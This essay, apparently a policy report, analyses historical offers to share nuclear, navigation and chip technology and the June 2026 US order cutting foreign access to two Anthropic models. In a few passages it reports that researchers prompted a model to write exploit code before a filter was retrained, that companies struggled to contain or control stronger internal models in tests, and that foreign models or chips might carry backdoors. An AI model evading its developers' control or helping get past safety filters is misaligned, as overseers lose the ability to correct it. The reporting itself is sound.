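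Gorbachev's argument about milk factories is a good one. A government that means to share its most powerful technology later can easily show this now by selling ordinary technology. The United States had refused to do so for years, so Gorbachev could infer that it would also refuse when the stakes were higher. His other remarks need more caution. He said that the Soviet response to SDI would be "asymmetrical", meaning cheaper ways of defeating the shield than building one. He also said that SDI did not concern him militarily, yet he let the summit fail over it the next day.

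The views of Reagan's own advisers justified much of Gorbachev's doubt about the offer. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record that they discussed it again in February 1987. George Shultz, the secretary of state, reminded the others that they were offering to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He thought the whole world would benefit through the elimination of ballistic missiles. Caspar Weinberger said that sharing had always "scared the pants off some". Reagan suggested an international defence monitored by an international group, and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze warned that Moscow would try to pack the group. Reagan said "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement.

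The offer Gorbachev heard in October sounded like power sharing, because a Soviet shield would have protected the Soviet Union from an American strike. In Shultz's version, it had become benefit sharing. The offer also depended heavily on Reagan, and the timetable discussed at Reykjavik would have barred both sides from deploying defences until the end of 1996, almost eight years after he had to leave office.

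In the final session, Gorbachev asked for limits on the project. The Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), shows the two sides close to abolishing nuclear weapons within ten years. Reagan was willing to promise not to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in that time, but he wanted to go on testing as he thought the treaty allowed. Gorbachev insisted on keeping the tests inside the laboratory and said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed. Reagan said critics at home would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he cut his missiles while the Americans tested a shield in space. Neither man mentioned the offer to share the shield in this last exchange.

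Reagan described the sequence on television the next day in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), kept by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The United States would do its research and let Soviet observers watch the tests. If the system worked, both sides would scrap their missiles, and then the United States would share the benefits. As in Baruch's plan, the leading power would get what it wanted before its rival received a share.

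Within weeks, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research, according to Politburo notes of 30 October described by the History News Network. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and a deal was no longer possible. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and a treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. The promise to share probably had little to do with this. Soviet scientists had come to doubt that the shield would work. In a memoir quoted in the State Department's notes, Gorbachev's interpreter recalled hearing the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov say at Reykjavik that hitting targets on earth from space would be extremely difficult and not be worth the cost. In terms of Patell and Guest's game, Moscow lowered its estimate of the probability that a decisive advantage was possible. The United States never deployed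 the shield Reagan had described, so nobody learned whether it would have kept the promise to share.

### Reactors, and who may make the fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest thing to a lasting sharing bargain. According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a draft that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Many other governments refused to accept a system in which five countries kept the bomb and everyone else got nothing. American intelligence had judged that several of these countries could build one within a decade. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the text. Article III now requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic development, and Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use.

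Stafford and Trager argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits their model. In their account, the nuclear powers agreed to help other countries with reactors because several were worryingly close to building a bomb, and most of the rest were far enough from one to accept the help instead. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Scholars disagree about how much sharing reactor technology helped keep that number low. According to Stafford and Trager, the historian Dane Swango holds that the United States did not consider itself bound to help members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped some countries outside it. Stafford and Trager respond that the promise of help was essential to winning over the countries that would have to forgo the bomb.

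Egypt and Ukraine have been cited as countries that civil nuclear help, along with alliances, persuaded not to build or keep nuclear weapons. Egypt's history supports this only weakly. It signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, two years after making peace with Israel. Ratification opened the way to a nuclear agreement with the United States, and Egypt planned several power stations, but it shelved them after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It began building its first in 2022, with Russian help. Egypt had by then kept its promise for four decades without a nuclear power station, so American aid and the peace with Israel probably mattered more than civil nuclear help.

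Ukraine is a better example of sharing, and a more worrying one, because it received the benefits it was promised but not lasting security. When the Soviet Union dissolved, about 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian soil, though Moscow held the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for power station fuel containing about 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, to be supplied in step with the first 200 warheads. Both countries carried out the exchange, and the last warheads left in 1996. In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Keeping that promise required no sacrifice from Russia until it wanted to break it, which it did in 2014 and again in 2022, when its troops also captured Ukraine's largest nuclear power station.

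The hardest question under Article IV is who may make reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Most of the work is removing unwanted atoms in the early stages, so enriching uranium to 4% takes roughly two thirds of the work needed for a bomb. A country that enriches its own fuel is therefore well on the way to making uranium for a weapon, so suppliers have tried to persuade others to buy fuel instead.

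A country that buys reactor fuel will worry that its supplier might cut it off. To address this, the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a fuel bank at a metal plant in Kazakhstan in 2017 and stocked it in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to load one large reactor. Donors gave $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. A country whose supply has failed can buy from the bank at the market price if it has an inspection agreement in force and no unresolved finding against it. No country used the bank in its first five years. Because the Agency owns the stock and keeps it outside the supplier's territory, an American or Russian president cannot simply withhold it.

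The bank's conditions also limit the reassurance. The bank helps a country that loses its supply over a trade dispute or a war, but not one that the suppliers accuse of cheating, which is the accusation a country like Iran would expect to face.

The United Arab Emirates accepted the bargain. In 2008 it announced that it would neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium from used fuel, and a 2009 agreement with the United States made this binding. If the United States gives another country in the region better terms, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate. A South Korean group then won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors, which produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. In 2012 the Emirates signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, among them French, Russian and British companies, so a dispute with one government would not shut the reactors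 down.

In the mid-1970s Iran, then ruled by the Shah, lent France $1 billion and took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a company building an enrichment plant in southern France, with a right to a tenth of its output. Oliver Meier recounts the dispute that followed in *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* (2006). After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its nuclear contracts and stopped paying. When it later changed its mind and asked for the uranium, France refused. A 1991 settlement repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in total. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any fuel from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as the reason for making their own fuel.

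The grievance is real, but it omits Iran's own withdrawal and explains only part of what followed. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987 from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and it concealed the enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group revealed it in 2002. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run a weapons programme until 2003. The secrecy suggests that Iran wanted more than electricity. Iran accepted Russian fuel for its one power station, at Bushehr, but it was unwilling to depend on foreign supply, and in 2006 it turned down a Russian proposal to do all its enrichment on Russian soil.

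Under a 2015 agreement, Iran kept a small uranium enrichment programme under close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran then expanded its enrichment, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. The United States can argue that tolerating even limited enrichment left Iran a path to a bomb, while Iran can argue that the leading power kept its word for less than three years.

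### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the most generous of the four offers. The American military built it to guide ships, aircraft and weapons. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver uses signals from four satellites to work out where it is. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, the Reagan administration announced that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free once it was ready.

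At first the military deliberately added errors to the civil GPS signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. A presidential directive of 1996 promised to end this within ten years, and Congress wrote free civil service into law the following year. President Clinton switched the errors off in May 2000, and in 2007 the government said that its next generation of satellites would not be able to produce them. This is about as strong as an access guarantee can get, because the United States gave up a means of breaking it. GPS is also a broadcast, so the United States cannot cut off one user without denying the signal to everyone nearby. It can still jam the signal across a region in wartime.

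The Europeans decided to build their own system, Galileo, anyway. President Chirac of France said in 2001 that relying on GPS would make Europe a vassal of the United States. European governments also wanted contracts for their industry. Washington objected that Galileo might interfere with American military signals, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2004.

China took a share in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation project, in October 2003, agreeing to contribute €200 million. It hoped to gain technology and a say in a system that the United States did not run. The Europeans never intended to give China the encrypted signal reserved for governments, and American officials pressed them to keep China at a distance. When the European Union took the project into full public ownership after 2006, China had no vote that could have stopped the change. It had no seat on the new managing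 body, and procurement rules soon shut Chinese companies out of the main contracts.

China launched the first satellite of its second-generation BeiDou system in April 2007, offered a regional service from 2012 and completed a global one in 2020. The programme began in 1994, according to a 2016 Chinese government white paper, and the first satellites went up in 2000, three years before the Galileo agreement. Losing its place in Galileo probably sped up a project that China would have pursued anyway.

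A popular story gives a different origin for BeiDou. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate voters before a presidential election. According to a November 2009 *South China Morning Post* article, one missile landed as intended, but the Chinese lost track of two others. They concluded that the United States had cut off their GPS signal, and after this humiliation they decided to build their own system.

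The evidence for this is thin. The article appeared 13 years after the event and relied on the recollection of a retired Chinese officer, and neither government has published a record that confirms it. Missiles of that type steered mainly by instruments that need no outside signal. Denying GPS over the strait would also have affected the many airliners and merchant ships there, and there are no well-known reports of such disruption. The programme was also already two years old by then, so the dates do not fit. Still, the story shows what Chinese officers believed the United States could do to them, and that belief matters more to a decision about depending on a rival than whether the signal really failed.

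### Who accepted access and who built their own

A government that trusts the provider to defend it has less to fear from depending on the provider's technology. The table compares the recipients on that point.

| Recipient | What it could have | American protection | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | A part in international control of the atom | No | Built a bomb |
| Soviet Union, 1986 | The benefits of a missile shield | No | Asked for limits on testing |
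| Egypt | Help with reactors | Partial, from 1979 | Gave up the option of a bomb |
| Ukraine | Reactor fuel and promises about its borders | No | Gave up its warheads |
| United Arab Emirates | Reactors and fuel | Yes | Renounced enrichment |
| Iran, since 1979 | Foreign fuel | No | Built its own enrichment |
| European Union | Free GPS | Yes, for most members | Built Galileo |
| China | Free GPS and a stake in Galileo | No | Built BeiDou |

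Countries under American protection often accept access to a technology, while rivals mostly build their own, as the Soviet Union did after Intelsat. Two cases in the table are exceptions. Ukraine gave up its warheads without an alliance, but it was nearly bankrupt and could not have launched them. The Europeans had an alliance but still wanted a navigation system they controlled. They could afford one, and they kept using GPS in the meantime. France had likewise built its own bomb, which it tested in 1960 while a member of NATO.

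The table also fits a different explanation, that what matters is whether a country can build the technology itself. The Soviet Union, China and the Europeans had the engineers and the money, while the Emirates had only the money. Eight rows from four cases are too few to distinguish the two explanations, particularly since the cases were picked for their resemblance to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing only about the Baruch Plan, say that one large shock could have led to a different outcome, and they advise readers to learn from how the decision makers reasoned. The Soviet records are the most useful for that purpose. In both 1946 and 1986, the Soviet Union mainly demanded that the United States accept limits on what it could do, and accept them early.

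AI differs from these technologies in ways that mostly make it harder to share. Baruch could offer the bomb because the American government owned everything to do with it, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and would have to agree to share them or be forced to. Inspectors can find a uranium plant or a nuclear test more easily than a training run. A country that buys reactor fuel can measure its contents, but it could not be sure that a foreign model or chip had no backdoor. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it, and a state that ran its ministries on a rival's AI would have special reason to worry about this.

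The Soviet Union could also end its fear by building an arsenal that could survive an attack, after which further American warheads added little danger. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point for AI. A rival that built its own models might still lose ground every month, and would have reason to keep demanding limits after it had caught up. But China is much better placed to build its own models than the Soviet Union was to build a bomb. The Soviet Union needed three years after Baruch's speech to test one, while Chinese models are only months behind.

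The navigation and fuel cases suggest ways to share AI with countries outside the race. An open-weight model resembles GPS in that the provider cannot single out a user, and it is safer for the user because no one can jam it. Buying from several suppliers, as the Emirates do for fuel, would protect a country better than one supplier's guarantee. An AI version of the fuel bank could also hold internationally owned chips and model weights in a neutral country. But unlike the uranium in Kazakhstan, which will still be usable in 20 years, a stored model falls behind within months. The leader would have to keep replacing it with newer ones, and the recipient doubts that the leader would continue to do so.

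## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, a single US government letter ended everyone's access to two American AI models. By contrast, the United States cannot easily stop one country from using GPS. Washington did not break a pledge, because it had never promised foreigners access to the models. But any American company that made such a pledge would need the government's permission to keep it, and the letter is the clearest evidence so far that this permission can end suddenly.

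### The order

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks most requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. An official says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June that the administration first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the American government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

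Bloomberg News saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its story. Anthropic needed a licence to let any "foreign person" use the models, in any country, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick did not explain why. The rule applied to British and Japanese users as much as to Chinese ones, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It made no exception for staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

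The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence, but before June 2026 it had mostly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for a letter as broad as the one to Anthropic. Lutnick relied partly on a rule meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced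 AI Models* (2026) explains, but applied it worldwide. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Before June, a foreign government could reasonably have thought that American export law did not reach a model it used over the internet. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

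Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the order denied allies something they could have got from a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and the government says it made its own assessment, which it has not published.

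Access came back in stages.

| Dates (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list, with their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, while foreign partners waited |

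The government ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short.

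It could do so quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Therefore, an allied government that wanted to protect its access could not count on American diplomats having a say before the next letter went out.

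### Trusted partners

The G7 summit at Évian opened three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*, that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". Renda thought the United States had begun to use its AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI.

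President Macron sought to restore access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks among G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". Under the resulting formula, selected states or companies would get access if they accepted American conditions on use and oversight. Macron argued that Europe needed Mythos to defend its energy, water, communications and health networks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the formula a compromise and warns that it would rank America's allies, with some trusted to use the best models and others left as ordinary customers.

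According to The State of AI, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the cut-off before the summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. At the summit he still accepted American leadership of the coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed. The two positions are compatible because a country that can't build its own frontier models will depend on someone else's, and in a joint body it might at least get a hearing before the supplier cuts it off.

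France had a little more room to bargain. Macron had held a call with Xi Jinping before the summit, and Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw this as an effort to use China as leverage against the United States. Most offers to share AI with friendly states are meant to draw them away from China. The order may have had the opposite effect, although nothing suggests that France replaced American models with Chinese ones.

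After the summit, the phrase "trusted partners" remained in use but had a narrower meaning. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These were the organisations listed in an annex, reportedly more than 100, and Anthropic described those that regained access as American. A French engineer working for a listed company could use the model, but the French government could not unless it was also listed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

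On 1 July Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Glasswing's foreign partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, still listed as unresolved whether the administration's rules stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. It was therefore unclear whether the rules allowed the arrangement Macron had wanted, in which allies had a recognised place.

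### Voluntary review

Those rules began with an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the cut-off. In it, he asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A developer would give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release so that officials could assess it, above all for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer and the officials would choose trusted partners to receive it early. The order stated explicitly that it created no "mandatory governmental licensing".

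The administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Scoop* (Axios, 4 August 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

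Conner calls this a "de facto" licensing system, and argues the case in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Companies take part because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the cut-off, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and released it only to partners whose names it had shared with officials. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI got approval for a broad release on 8 July.

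The administration's supporters see it as standardizing what companies already did. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that OpenAI already gave trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills, and argues that a standard procedure lets the government learn about dangers in time to protect the public. Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same over Mythos, and mainly objects to the secrecy and the lack of any law behind it.

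Conner's description fits the evidence better. Kessler told Congress that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that skip the voluntary route, and that the companies now know this. But Anthropic and OpenAI each waited less than three weeks for a broad release, so on this record the system has delayed access far more than it has denied it.

A foreign government that has been promised American models has two further reasons to worry about this system. The first is timing. If the promise takes effect on release day, the American government may already have had the model for 30 days, which is a long time for an intelligence service if the model can find unknown flaws in other countries' software. The second is secrecy, because nobody can judge how secure the promise is without knowing the rules that might override it.

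Washington could also keep its promise by sending a weaker product. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems. Anthropic already has two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 has reduced abilities in cyber operations, biology and AI research. A rival that received Fable 5 would get help with medicine, engineering and office work, which is benefit sharing, but not the abilities that bear on its security. Supplying those would be power sharing, which American officials are unlikely to offer. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

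Most of these problems do not apply to open-weight models, because the framework does not cover them and a letter cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Washington could still discourage the release of new ones.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

AI companies may also limit access to their models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal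 does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

If a company adopted that policy, an access guarantee would cover only lesser models, even if the company fully honoured the guarantee. The gap could be large, because an internal model can help to build its successor. If research ran ten times faster, holding each model back for six months would leave customers abroad behind by five years of progress at the earlier pace, even if they could buy the newest model on sale.

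A rival could ask for a guarantee that covers every model the company uses itself. This would be much harder to grant, since the company may be holding a model back because it is dangerous to release. An agreement that limited what the company did with its internal models would avoid that difficulty. The United States could promise, for example, that no unreleased model would design its successor without outside inspectors present. Such a promise would give China no technology, but China would be less likely to suddenly find itself years behind.

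### What a rival can infer

In some ways the June cut-off was mild. It lasted 18 days and affected two models that had been on the market for three days. The government seems to have been worried about hackers, not trying to extract anything from its allies. For an ordinary customer, dependence on American models could still be worthwhile. Suppose a German engineering firm gets 10% more done with the best American model than with the best alternative, and does no work while its access is cut off. With a cut-off of 18 days every year, the firm would lose 18 days' work, but the model would add about 35 days' work over the rest of the year.

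A rival state would judge the risk differently, because it would fear losing access at the worst time. Washington would be most tempted to cut China off during a crisis over Taiwan, when 18 days without access could matter more than years of earlier access. If China had stopped training its own frontier models as part of a bargain, it would also have nothing as good to fall back on. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long agreement. If Beijing put the chance of a cut-off at 10% a year, it would expect only about a 35% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

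The quick return of access is also less reassuring for China than for Germany. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order cut off Americans too, just as the company was preparing to go public. Company staff negotiated with officials every day, and allied leaders complained to President Trump in person. A cut-off that affected only China would not harm American users, and few people in Washington would argue for ending it. If American companies learn to check nationality reliably, the government could also exclude allies with less harm to itself, and the next order might last longer.

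China lost little directly from the order, since Anthropic already refused to serve the country, but the order was evidence of how far China could trust a future promise. If a country that shares intelligence and military bases with the United States can lose access in one evening, China has little reason to expect better treatment. A company's own guarantee would add almost no reassurance, because Anthropic could not lawfully have kept one after 5:21 pm on 12 June.

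A letter from the commerce secretary could not override a treaty that the Senate had approved and American courts could enforce directly. The treaty could require consultation before any cut-off, or exempt named hospitals and power grids. But governments usually insist on a national security exception in trade agreements, and Lutnick cited national security powers in June. Washington would probably demand the same exception for AI, and the treaty would then not protect a rival in the cases it worries about most.

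A notice period might be easier to agree on. With six months' warning, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most allied customers could have changed suppliers in an orderly way before the June shutdown. The warning would help China less if it had closed its frontier laboratories, because it would probably need years to rebuild them. If China had kept them running, the warning would help it more, but the United States would have received little restraint in return for access.

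## How Beijing and Washington have answered each other's offers

American chips, unlike Anthropic's models, were on offer to China for most of 2026. Chinese companies ordered huge numbers of them, but their own government stopped most of the orders. China also made offers that year, and American politicians reacted with similar suspicion.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip, introduced in 2023, to approved customers in China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the chip Washington had previously cleared for export to China, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

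In January 2026, the Commerce Department set the terms for Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Nvidia had to send each chip through the United States for an outside inspection and pay the Treasury 25% of every sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Buyers had to pass vetting and rule out military use. Nvidia could sell China no more than half as much as it sold to American customers, and each company Washington cleared could buy up to 100,000 chips.

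These terms still allowed a lot of chips, but Chinese companies wanted more. According to *Nvidia's chips are back in China?* (Carroll, 2026), they had ordered over 2 million H200s for delivery in 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. In early January the Chinese government asked some of the companies to stop buying while it decided what to allow. Later that month the customs authorities told their agents not to let the chips in, and companies that had placed orders told Nvidia they could not complete them.

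Beijing made exceptions from the start. MERICS reports that it let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 chips between them in January, because Chinese chips could not yet meet the needs of companies building the largest models. Months passed without a delivery, partly because officials in Washington reportedly added security reviews. But by mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the next move was up to China. President Trump told reporters on the flight home from Beijing that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

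Beijing relaxed its block on Nvidia's H200 chips in July. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, though companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) puts the possible total below 200,000. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 on the mainland, together about 1% of the chips that Chinese companies had ordered (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Officials wanted the two companies to keep the rest of their allowances outside the mainland, for example in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong can't power them.

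In November the American side stopped the supply. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, who had spent years arguing for sales to China, resigned as chief executive. He had faced scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. On 17 November his temporary replacement, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would no longer ship H200s or other licensed chips of that generation to China, but gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*. At a roughly guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or 4% of the original orders.

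### Why Beijing refused

American officials say Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers. In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said Washington had decided to sell "not the best but lagging chips" to take customers from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. He thought Beijing had worked this out. TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports his remarks and adds that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry. The explanation is plausible because a company that can buy H200s has less reason to buy Huawei's chips and help Huawei improve them.

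Chinese officials may also have found the terms insulting. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly took offence and discouraged companies from buying the H20, the weaker chip then on sale. Paying a quarter of the price to the American Treasury can't have made the H200 more attractive. But resentment does not explain why Beijing kept the chips out in January 2026 and let some in that July, because the American terms were much the same both times.

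Beijing has also raised security concerns. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20, but Nvidia denied there were any. Sending every H200 through the United States for inspection gave Chinese officials another reason to worry about tampering. But Beijing was willing to let companies run most of their H200s outside the mainland, and a hidden off-switch would work just as well in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen. Fear of sabotage better explains why Beijing keeps American chips out of government systems, which already run on Chinese ones, than why it limits H200s in the mainland.

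The remaining explanation is that Beijing wants to control its own chip supply. This is hard to separate from protecting Huawei, because China needs a strong chip industry to stop depending on foreign suppliers. But officials approved purchases company by company, which let them decide how far each one would rely on Nvidia. A tariff would have protected Huawei's sales and brought in money without giving them that control. Analysts told Feng that the July approvals were a "middle-ground solution" to relieve a shortage of computing power while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better American ones.

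The H200 offer is an imperfect test of whether a rival cares more about benefits or control. It was a sale, and American officials had said publicly that they meant it to weaken a Chinese company. A government that refused it might still accept a vaccine. But the refusal shows that Beijing will overrule its own companies when access to a technology threatens its independence, much as it built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, when GPS was free. Beijing will also compromise when it faces a shortage, since it let in enough chips to ease the shortage but too few for its industry to rely on them.

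The refusal also hurt China less than it would appear from the numbers. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in datacentres outside China. In mid-November the Commerce Department moved to close that route with a new rule. It requires overseas datacentres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, and requires Nvidia to get additional licences to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using datacentres in third countries to get around existing controls.

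Events since then suggest that Beijing was right to be cautious. A Chinese company that had planned its datacentres around the H200 would have lost its supplier less than a year after Trump approved the sales, without Washington having to break its word. Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy H200s under licence, and blamed weak sales on a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

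The timing of American restrictions also depends on diplomacy. Tang reports that Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company suspected of diverting chips. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The delay helped Chinese buyers for a while, but it showed them that their access could depend on relations between the two governments.

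### A Chinese organisation for sharing AI

Chinese officials describe AI as an "international public good" that every country should be able to use. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to put this into practice. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the United Nations, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

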